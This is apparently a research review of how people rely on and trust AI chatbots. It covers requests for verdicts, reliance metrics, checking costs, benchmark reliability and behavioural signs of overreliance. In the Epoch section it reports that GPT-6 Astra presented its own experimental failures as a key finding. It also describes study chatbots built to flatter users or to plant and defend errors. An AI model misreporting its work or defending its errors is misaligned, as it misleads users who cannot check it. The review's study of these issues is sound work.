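As a share of all the donors' prompts, however, oracle use stayed flat. The two results are compatible because donors were also using AI for more things. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages in a year, including 250 personal questions, 125 of which ask for a verdict. The next year she sends 2,000 messages, including 430 personal questions, 250 of which ask for a verdict. Requests for a verdict rise from 50 to 58 per cent of her personal questions but remain at 12.5 per cent of all her messages. In the actual data, a sharp fall in ghost-writing requests accounts for part of the lack of change. Excluding the writing roles, oracle use also rose as a share of all prompts. The number of oracle requests per donor grew by a factor of 2.27 each year, slightly faster than the number of messages.

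This is weak evidence about the general public. Of 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 met the criteria and 52 finished the study. WildChat, which covers about a year, shows no significant change in the overall share of oracle use. The models also improved greatly while the donors were using them, and people who get better advice have a reason to ask for more. In ThoughtTrace, rates of oracle use were higher among men, people aged 34 and under, and those who used AI at least weekly. Younger donors also had higher rates, but with so few people that could be chance.

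### What users notice about their own requests

Before uploading their histories, the donors ranked the roles in which they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Decision-maker came third in their combined rankings but was the most frequent role in their messages, while deliberator came second in the rankings but was the second least frequent. Donors had ranked an oracle role near the bottom or left it out in 49 per cent of the cases where it was among their three most frequent, compared with 19 per cent for the alternative roles.

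Some of this gap may come from the questionnaire, which described the deliberator role as help getting more information to make a judgment. A donor who had looked up facts before buying a car could reasonably tick that box, but the model would have classed the same messages as factual questions and given them no role. This is less of a problem for the decision-maker role, which the questionnaire described plainly as having AI decide what to do.

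After seeing charts of their own use, 92 per cent of the donors agreed that the report was accurate. Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 19 named less oracle use as the change they wanted to make. The largest group, 24, wanted AI to answer personal questions with an equal balance of direction and help with their own thinking. The role was not fixed for at least one donor, who described asking AI for decisions when under stress and wanting to work things out alone once life had settled down.

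### Asking an AI what one would not ask a person

The experiment tested whether people ask for verdicts because they are talking to an AI or would ask anyone. Each of 520 Americans chose a dilemma of their own, such as whether to ask for a raise or write to a friend they had lost touch with, and discussed it for six to eight turns. About half talked to a partner labelled as AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but their partner was also a language model, told to play a human, and its replies were sent after realistic delays.

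People used their partner as an oracle in 20.0 per cent of messages when it was labelled AI, compared with 11.1 per cent when it was labelled human. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. The result held after the researchers excluded 68 people who found the human label hard to believe.

A model that plays a human probably talks differently from one that acts as an assistant, so its manner, and not just the label, may have discouraged requests for a decision. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked separately at each participant's second message, which followed a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9 against 7.9 per cent, but one reply is enough to set the tone of a conversation. A cleaner test would show both groups identical replies under different labels.

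Participants asked the supposed AI for verdicts nearly twice as often as they asked the other partner, but they did not trust it detectably more. The average trust ratings for the two partners were 5.56 and 5.68. Both groups also moved about equally far from their initial leanings. Participants who sent at least one oracle message moved further than those who sent none, but this may be because people who are less settled are more likely both to ask for verdicts and to change their minds.

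People's image of AI may also matter. Before the conversation, participants in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI. Each standard deviation increase in the metaphor's warmth was associated with 55 per cent higher odds of sending at least one oracle message, which asks for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people consult AI as an oracle because it seems both competent and kind.

There is better evidence that the AI's own behaviour affects what people ask of it. In a three-week trial on sycophancy, researchers randomly assigned 1,015 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle use made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 per cent of those to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent of those to the balanced one. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because contradiction had the same effect. Both of the slanted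 chatbots also handed out more verdicts than the balanced one, so people may have asked for more of what they were already getting. (That possibility is one reason why Cheng and colleagues went on to test ways of making models less oracular.)

Changing the chatbot's behaviour raised oracle use by roughly a quarter, whereas in the experiment with labels, the rate was 80 per cent higher for the partner labelled AI than for the one labelled human. The label therefore probably contributed to the difference, unless playing a human changes a model's conversation much more than flattery or contradiction does, which is quite possible.

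### Tools, collaborators and authorities

Based on interviews with 31 academics about their research and teaching, *Classifying Epistemic Relationships in Human-AI Interaction* (Yang and Ma, 2025) identifies five relationships people have with AI: epistemic abstention, instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration and authority displacement. Yang and Ma coded how each person assessed AI, what type of trust they placed in it, how they saw their own standing as someone who knows the subject, what activities were involved, and what metaphors they used. Interviews suit this purpose because prompt counts reveal little about what users think of the AI or of their own competence.

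As the names suggest, the list runs from keeping AI out of one's intellectual work to letting it replace an authority. Co-agency collaboration is the closest to a reasoning partner. In the 2026 published version, *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, Yang and Ma stress that the relationships depend on the practice in which they occur. This fits the donor who wanted decisions only under stress. It also means that asking people whether they see AI as a tool or a collaborator will produce a misleadingly simple answer, since an academic might delegate a reference list to AI but refuse to let it help with an argument. Interviews with 31 academics can't establish how common each relationship is.

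People may also describe AI in one way and treat it in another. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* that knowledge workers approach conversational systems as tools but interact with them much as they would with people. A similar pattern appears in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews with weekly chatbot users in the United States and India about how they follow the news. The interviewees had little patience with errors in fixed text, but when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, they gently told it to try again. Well over half remembered getting inaccurate information at least once, and it had not discouraged them.

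This tolerance is reasonable when people use AI as a reasoning partner but riskier when they use it as a source. The same interviewees used chatbots to get an overview of a topic and saw themselves as the final judges of what was true, yet most took links as proof that an answer was accurate and rarely opened them. One American said there was no need to double-check because you always can. These users felt they were working with the chatbot, but they accepted many of its factual claims without checking them.

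### Trusting little and using much

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a study from January 2026, eight graduate students in computer science trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. They compared explanations of topics in electrical engineering, a field they knew only in part. Each question came with correct and incorrect explanations from both human and AI sources. The students first judged pairs without labels, then with either accurate or swapped labels, and finally with the other kind.

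Students trusted teaching assistants because they had taught the material and knew where students struggled. But students were afraid that asking them for help would make them look incompetent or bother someone. AI was available at two in the morning, and nobody would see what they had asked it. One student knew that AI made things up but still used it "way more than I probably should". The researchers conclude that beliefs about competence drive trust, while convenience and social discomfort drive reliance. If they are right, making a chatbot more accurate or transparent could change how much students trust it without changing how much they use it.

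Reliance has a looser meaning here than in most experiments. The students reported how often they turned to AI, but the study did not record how often they adopted its answers. The student who used it too much also mentioned being able to check its answers in private. Someone who consults a doubtful source every day but verifies its answers relies on it less than someone who consults it once a month and believes everything it says. The interviews therefore don't show whether these students accepted more wrong answers than their distrust would suggest.

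A larger group also cited convenience. When Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 donors why they took personal questions to AI, 81 per cent chose its availability, 65 per cent said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58 per cent said it felt less judgmental. A user can have all of these reasons without thinking AI gives better advice.

### Does the role itself change trust?

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to expect trust to work differently when AI is a collaborator. Most models of trust in automation are meant to explain whether an operator will rely on a machine, but team members also need trust to share information and to work without constantly monitoring one another. Earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that trust in robots depended mostly on the robot, while trust in AI also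 depended on the user's expertise, the level of risk and how long the two had worked together. McGrath and colleagues infer that communication and shared history should matter more when the AI is a collaborator. They offer this as theory, without new data. Their definition of teamwork requires a shared objective, mutual dependence and exchanges over time, so it doesn't cover a single conversation about a job offer.

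To test whether the AI's role affects trust, researchers could give everyone the same AI, randomly assign some people to get a verdict from it and others to work through the problem with it, and compare how much the two groups trust it. Such experiments seem scarce. Several related studies vary the label or the subject instead, and they support only limited conclusions.

In the information-source role, labeling a text as AI-written lowers trust. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by either professionals or a language model, under labels that were sometimes false. Participants trusted the text more when the label named a human professional, whoever had actually written it. They also trusted the model's texts more than the professionals' texts. In the conversations about personal dilemmas, the label made no detectable difference to trust. The two results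 may differ because of who the AI was compared with, rather than the role it played. The human was a professional in the health study and supposedly another paid volunteer in the conversations, and people may trust an AI less than a professional but about as much as a stranger.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested whether people cooperate less in a group when they believe one member is an AI. Its 236 participants played in groups of three humans and one bot, which was labelled as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of their 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each token in the pot earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the player who gave it, so a player could earn more by keeping their tokens and letting the others contribute.

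Labelling the fourth player as an AI made no detectable difference to how much people gave, and the results rule out an average effect larger than five tokens. This is weak evidence about trust in AI advice, because the AI gave players no information to believe or doubt, and they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what it had done. The experiment also varied the fourth player's identity but not its role, so it can't show whether people trust an AI more as a teammate than as a tool.

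Even a well-designed study would have difficulty comparing people's trust in AI across roles, because an AI acts differently depending on what people ask it for. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put questions to 14 models and then challenged their answers. The models referred the user to an outside expert or source in 28 per cent of their replies when the question asked for advice (57 per cent for health advice), compared with 6 per cent for questions of fact and 3 per cent for explanations. Some of this difference comes from the challenges, because the researchers told models that they were unqualified or could do harm only in advice tasks. Still, a user who trusts a chatbot less on legal advice than on legal facts may just be following the chatbot's own suggestion to see a lawyer.

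The donors' oracle use hardly differed between work and relationships. Over the two years to August 2026, it made up 14.7 per cent of their messages about work and learning and 14.8 per cent of those about relationships and social life. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people come to expect correct answers when they ask factual questions, and carry that expectation over to personal ones. However, the figures don't establish that the donors trusted AI equally on both subjects, because asking for a verdict is not the same as trusting it, and many of the questions about work were also personal, such as whether to confront a manager. Sun and colleagues did measure trust, and found no difference between general health information, questions about symptoms and questions about treatment, but all of these call for expert knowledge.

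How much people trust AI may depend more on the stakes than on the subject. CNTI's interviewees checked what chatbots told them about legal rights and procedures against government or law-firm websites, and one American relied fully on chatbots only for things that didn't matter much.

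## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Reliance on an AI is appropriate when a user accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one. Accepting an incorrect answer is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Many experiments report how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected incorrect advice.

Such a count can include cases where the user agreed with the advice but wasn't influenced by it. If the engineer already believes that she needs 330 days abroad and the chatbot gives the same number, she is counted as accepting correct advice even if she paid no attention to it. If she already believes in the 183-day rule and the chatbot also states it, she is counted as accepting incorrect advice, although she would have made the same mistake alone.

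### Answering before and after the advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this problem with a design from research on how people take advice from one another. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. When the first answer differs from the AI's, the final answer reveals which of the two the participant followed. The researchers set aside the questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two shares from the rest:

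Relative AI reliance = (cases where the user was wrong, the AI was right, and the user switched to the right answer) / (all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the user was right, the AI was wrong, and the user kept the right answer) / (all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the engineer answers 100 yes-or-no questions about tax in this way, and never changes an answer that matches the chatbot's.

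| Who was right at first | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only the chatbot | 30 | 24 |
| Only the engineer | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The chatbot raised her score from 60 to 78, but she would have scored 80 by copying all its answers. She would have scored 90 with perfect discrimination, meaning that she always sided with whoever was right. By the simple count, she accepted 74 of 80 correct answers (92.5 per cent) and rejected 4 of 20 incorrect ones (20 per cent). These rates differ from the relative measures because the simple count includes the 60 questions on which she and the chatbot agreed.

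Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. The engineer's reliance doesn't meet that standard, because she scored 78 with the AI and the AI scored 80 alone. Her final score is 50 + 30 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance), so raising her relative AI reliance adds three times as many points as raising her relative self-reliance by the same amount.

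The sum of the two shares also helps show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Someone who can't, and who follows the AI in 70 per cent of disagreements, will on average correct 70 per cent of their errors and keep 30 per cent of their right answers. These shares add up to 1, as they would at any other rate of following. A sum above 1, such as the engineer's 1.2, is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad.

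This sum suggests a different reading of an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdicts had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72. The researchers concluded that these participants were good at recognising wrong advice but made too little use of right advice. However, the two shares add up to only about 1.01. Participants switched to the AI's answer about 30 per cent of the time when it was right and 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than skill. In a second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, the sum was 1.08.

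Participants lost little by ignoring this AI, because it was right on only half of the reviews they saw. It normally classified 86 per cent of such reviews correctly, but the researchers needed many wrong verdicts to measure self-reliance and chose the reviews accordingly. A participant who noticed how often the AI was wrong had good reason to discount it.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure as a share of the initial gap between their estimates. If the engineer guesses that a flat in Lisbon rents for €1,000 a month, the chatbot says €1,600, and she settles on €1,300, the weight is 300/600, or 0.5. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that such a measure describes how much people rely on advice, and that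 it is harder to determine whether they should.

### Following too often, or on the wrong occasions

The engineer would have scored higher by following the chatbot every time, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But she also gave up six right answers for wrong ones, which looks like overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, find the same kind of contradiction in published research and resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from whether they do so on the right occasions.

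They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. The engineer followed the chatbot in 30 of 40 disagreements, so her level is 75 per cent. They then compare her score with three others:

- **The baseline** is the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone, which is 80 here.
- **The benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. It is 90 here if the available information is enough to identify all the chatbot's errors.
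- **The constrained benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the occasions.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between benchmark and baseline, so that they can compare experiments.)

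The engineer followed the chatbot 30 times, which is also the number of disagreements in which it was right. An ideal decision-maker who followed it equally often would score 90, so she has no reliance loss, and all 12 of her missing points are discrimination loss. Suppose her husband takes the same test and gives the same first answers but is less willing to change them. He corrects 18 of his 30 errors and keeps 8 of his 10 right answers.

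| | Engineer | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Disagreements in which they followed the chatbot | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Best possible score at that level | 90 | 80 |
| Actual score | 78 | 76 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 10 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 4 |

Their scores are almost the same, but they need different help. The husband would gain most from learning how accurate the chatbot is. The engineer already follows it at the right rate but needs a way to recognise its errors. This resembles Lee and See's distinction between calibration and resolution, applied to behaviour instead of trust.

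Whether someone relies too much also depends on what information they have. If nothing about the questions or the answers helped the engineer identify the chatbot's errors, her best policy would be to always follow it (preemption). The benchmark would drop to 80 per cent, and at 75 per cent she would be relying on it too little.

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, which used fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants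 that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have done better than someone who simply copied it.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some made an initial prediction before seeing the AI's assessment, while others saw it immediately. Those who predicted first came closer to the ideal reliance level, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Researchers need an initial answer to measure reliance, but asking for one may change how people rely on the AI. Chatbot users often read the answer before forming their own, so these experiments may make people's reliance look better than it is in daily life.

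The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every question is different, because researchers can't observe how often the AI would be right on questions exactly like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen each outcome. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases.

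### When an answer is worth checking

Outside an experiment, a user can also check an answer before deciding whether to accept it. Checking takes time, so it makes sense only when the expected saving is greater than the cost:

Check if (chance of error) × (loss from an error) × (chance that the check catches it) > (cost of checking)

Suppose an error would cost $200, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, and checking takes $4 worth of time. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, so it is worth making. At 2 per cent, it saves $3.20, which is less than the $4 it costs. The break-even error rate is 2.5 per cent.

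The stakes can change this threshold a lot. If using the wrong tax rule would cost the engineer $5,000, and reading the IRS page takes $5 worth of her time and would almost certainly reveal the mistake, she should check unless the chance of error is below about 0.1 per cent.

The relevant error rate is the one for the kind of question being asked. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 1 per cent of easy questions and 11 per cent of hard ones, and a user asks four easy questions for every hard one. The overall error rate is 3 per cent, which is above the 2.5 per cent threshold, so a user who knows only the average will check everything and gain $0.80 per question. A user who can tell the two kinds apart will check only the hard questions and gain an average of $2.72 per question, counting easy and hard ones together, because each check of a hard question saves an average of $17.60 and costs $4.

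The rule assumes that checking never leads the user to reject a right answer, and that a small chance of a large loss is no worse than a certain loss equal to its average. An answer that isn't worth checking under this rule may still be unsafe to rely on. If the only available check catches one error in five, checking at a 5 per cent error rate saves $2 on average, less than the $4 it costs, but without the check the user still faces an expected loss of $10. She may be better off finding a more reliable source or not acting on the answer.

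Someone who follows the rule will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and the four-way count will record this as overreliance. Guo and colleagues mention Fok and Weld's distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by whether the strategy was sensible, given how well the person and the AI could be expected to perform. Accepting an unchecked answer from a source that is wrong 2 per cent of the time can be a sensible strategy even when that answer turns out to be wrong.

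### How errors accumulate in reasoning

An error rate that is tolerable in a single answer can be serious in a chain of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on ten steps, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. With 20 steps, it falls to 67 per cent. For a ten-step argument to be 98 per cent reliable, each step would have to be about 99.8 per cent reliable.

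This affects what is worth checking. With the same $200 loss and 80 per cent catch rate, catching errors in the ten-step argument would save about $29 on average. Checking every step at $4 each would cost $40, more than it would save. A single independent check of the conclusion with the same catch rate would be worthwhile even at $20.

The calculation is too pessimistic for some reasoning. One misunderstanding can cause errors in several steps, and when errors occur together, more arguments are free of error than the formula predicts. Some conclusions also don't depend on every step. If the engineer has ten separate reasons for moving to Lisbon and one turns out to be false, she still has nine. But if her plan requires her to qualify for the tax exclusion, her husband to find work and her father to manage alone, it fails when any one of these assumptions is wrong.

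### How reliable AI is now

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The five highest-ranked models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated that these five models would answer all four variants correctly four times each an average of 85.8 per cent of the time.

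The leading models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary simple questions than in this test, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. The test also excluded specialist knowledge, such as tax law, and the models had no search engine.

The pattern of a model's errors helps in deciding how to check its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model and the most consistent of the 18, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right on every try in only 70 per cent of the groups of 16 tries, but it achieved this in 92.4 per cent because it nearly always gave the same verdict on the same question. In sets of four tries, it was right every time on 97.5 per cent of the questions, wrong every time on 2.1 per cent, and mixed on 0.4 per cent. Asking this model the same question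 again would rarely expose an error, unless its wrong answers differed from one another. Asking again would help much more with the weakest model, which had mixed results on 31 per cent of the questions.

Rewording the question may be a better test. Among the 12 highest-ranked models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, and most four-question groups with any failures had them on only one question. A user could therefore change the details of a problem and check whether the AI still answers correctly, although she would need to know how the answer should change.

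AI answers about images call for more caution than answers about text alone. The nine highest-ranked models got all 16 tries right in 83 to 97 per cent of the text-only groups, compared with 64 to 89 per cent of the groups with images. Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of wrong answers. In another 8 per cent, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, much as ChatGPT did with the £25,000 savings allowance.

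People can easily misjudge which answers need checking. When Kelly and colleagues gave candidate questions to human volunteers, the categories people found hard tended to be easy for the models, and vice versa, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled to count objects and read text in images, which people found easy. The exact figure may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail. Still, the result suggests that someone who checks only the answers to questions she finds hard may miss many of the AI's errors.

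A model's expressions of doubt may not help a user much in judging when to rely on it. Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. The researchers did not measure hedging in correct answers, so it is unclear whether a hedge from any of these models is a sign of error.

There is less direct evidence about AI as a reasoning partner. The closest comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

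*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the output of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria for a human employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected the output or sent it back. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. For example, they could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The individual results were accurate, but the interpretation was wrong, and a user would have needed to understand the experiment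 to notice.

These scores probably underestimate how useful AI is to someone who thinks a problem through with it. Epoch asked for finished work, whereas a partner only has to contribute something the user can evaluate. Epoch also removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, so the remaining tasks are harder on average.

### Why joint reasoning is harder to measure

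Suppose the engineer discusses the ten questions that she and the chatbot both got wrong. She asks for its reasons, notices a faulty assumption, and corrects five of the answers. Her score rises from 78 to 83, which is better than either could do alone. But her relative AI reliance stays at 0.80 and her relative self-reliance at 0.40, because both measures exclude questions on which she and the chatbot initially agreed. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration rather than reliance, and therefore outside the scope of their measure. Guo and colleagues' framework also omits them, because its ideal decision-maker can only choose between the two original answers. Neither method therefore measures the main benefit of a good reasoning partner.

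Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why the older measures suit chatbots poorly. First, a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice, and the AI can influence how she frames the problem long before she reaches a conclusion. Second, a reply of several paragraphs can be partly right, and a user may accept its facts but reject its recommendation. Third, people ask the same chatbot about tax rules and career decisions, and only the tax questions have an agreed standard of correctness. Cheng and colleagues avoided the need for such a standard by counting requests for a verdict instead of measuring reliance itself.

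For open-ended tasks such as writing and planning, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's output a user adopts, for example by counting words or suggestions. This is easy to do but can mislead. The engineer might decide on her own to decline the job and then use 500 words from a chatbot in her letter, or she might adopt one sentence, "You will regret not going", and base her whole decision on it.

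They also propose judging reliance by its outcome. Overreliance is relying on the AI and failing to reach one's goal. Underreliance is failing to reach the goal without the AI when relying on it was the only way to succeed. This extends appropriate reliance to subjective questions, because someone can have a goal even when there is no correct answer. But only the definition of underreliance considers what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. If the engineer follows good advice and the Lisbon firm unexpectedly goes bankrupt, she has overrelied by this definition, even if staying would have turned out worse. Comparing the result with what she could have expected from her other options would avoid this problem, but researchers would find that definition much harder to apply.

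Their third proposal is to collect additional evidence, such as whether people open the sources, what follow-up questions they ask, how confident they become, and how much they learn. These measures let researchers study the process even when nobody can grade the conclusion. Rising confidence is a warning sign if the person's reasons have not improved, but it is reasonable if the conversation has answered a real objection. Researchers would therefore also have to examine what the person learned.

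### Signs of overreliance during a conversation

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. Their 77 participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They worked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible errors and defend them, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip. For the summary and the trip plan, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of the planted errors that remained in a participant's final work. For the ranking, they measured how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

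A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and compared the groups with the overreliance scores. Five patterns emerged:

- **Copying.** When planning the trip, people who overrelied usually copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
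- **Reading the task first.** People with low scores often read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high scores.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, some people who overrelied returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. Those with low scores tended to read the answer and then rank several items on their own.
- **Editing.** When summarising the article, people who overrelied moved quickly to obvious places on the page and pasted long passages. Those with low scores made small corrections to particular words and sentences.
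- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Nine people in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot's answer, and ended up accepting it. One wrote of discussing a disagreement with the chatbot that "it convinced me".

The last pattern suggests that follow-up questions are not always a sign of careful use. These participants noticed that something might be wrong, but they asked the chatbot that had made the error to resolve their doubts. This strategy was especially likely to fail in this study because the chatbot was instructed to defend its mistakes, whereas many real chatbots back down when challenged. Even so, a researcher who counted questions without checking where people looked for answers would have mistaken these participants for sceptics.

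The scoring may partly create the link between copying and overreliance. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will carry over more planted errors than someone who pastes a sentence, even if both read with equal care. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so some of the copying may reflect haste.

Liu and colleagues say that they have too little data to predict overreliance from behaviour. They also identified the patterns using errors they had planted in tasks with known answers. The same behaviour may mean something else in a decision like the engineer's. If she returns to the chatbot ten times in an evening, she may be letting it decide for her or testing a new objection each time.

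## How people decide to believe an AI's answer

Before the engineer believes the 183-day rule, she asks a chatbot about it or comes across an AI's answer she didn't ask for. She then judges whether the answer sounds right and whether to look it up. She could also decide that she doesn't know. Researchers have run experiments on each of these steps, mostly with short factual answers, and found that people often respond to features that have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

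### Asking, and being told without asking

Search engines now often give an AI answer whether or not the user wants one. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran each of 11,372 queries from collections of real searches through Google in seven countries. An AI answer appeared for 49 per cent of queries phrased as questions but only 16 per cent of those phrased as statements. By topic, it appeared for 51 per cent of health queries and 5 per cent of shopping queries. These shares have probably changed since, but someone who types a question may still be more likely to get an AI answer than someone who types keywords.

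When people have to ask for an AI's answer, they do so readily. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people six difficult questions about films and a button that would show them an AI's answer. In one experiment, participants could leave any question blank, but they pressed the button for an average of 5.4 questions when nothing was at stake and 4.9 when each answer could win or lose them ten cents.

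### Who gives the answer, and whether it sounds right

Labelling an answer as AI-generated usually makes people trust it less, as Sun and colleagues found with health texts. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults results for nine searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines". Everyone saw the same information, presented either as an AI answer or as ordinary search results. People who believed AI had produced it trusted it less and were less willing to share it. The difference was smaller among graduates, people who had worked in technology, and frequent users of AI.

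The label also affects how credible people find advice for an individual patient. In July 2025, for *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 Americans read conversations in which a fictional patient got advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility 3.53 when it came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not raise its score. The researchers excluded people who couldn't say who had given the advice, so the label may matter less to readers who pay less attention.

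Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, although both were accurate. The gap was 0.20 points for advice about diet and cholesterol, and 0.48 for chest pain. The larger gap may be reasonable, because the counterintuitive advice about chest pain was to treat it as acid reflux instead of going to hospital, and it is sensible to doubt that whoever says it. The diet result is better evidence that people rate correct advice lower because it surprises them. People can also believe a wrong answer because it fits what they expect. If the engineer has heard of a 183-day rule before, the chatbot's wrong answer will sound right to her.

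Landrum and colleagues also found that people who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" rated the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and was not found for ChatGPT. But earlier research links this attitude to avoiding doctors, so these people may be less likely to have anyone who would correct the AI.

People seem to trust a chatbot's wording no more than a Google search extract when they see it without a label or a conversation. McGrath, Cooper and Duenser (2024), in *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than …*, asked 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz. Each question came with an answer either from a model they call ChatGPT-3 or from the short extract that Google displays above its results. They found no overall difference in trust or in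 how often people accepted the answer. They ran the study in January 2024 with a model that is now old. Participants read fixed texts and were not told which kind of AI had supplied them. About 100 people saw each version, so the study could have missed a small difference.

### A conversational manner

A chatbot's conversational manner can make people more willing to believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt and got back false information in a more or less conversational style. One reply was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the more conversational version more.

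According to the researchers, the conversational style raised trust by suppressing the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. That belief would be a fair reason to doubt a chatbot's advice about a quarrel, but it has little bearing on whether ginger cures cancer, so trust rose for a reason unrelated to the claim.

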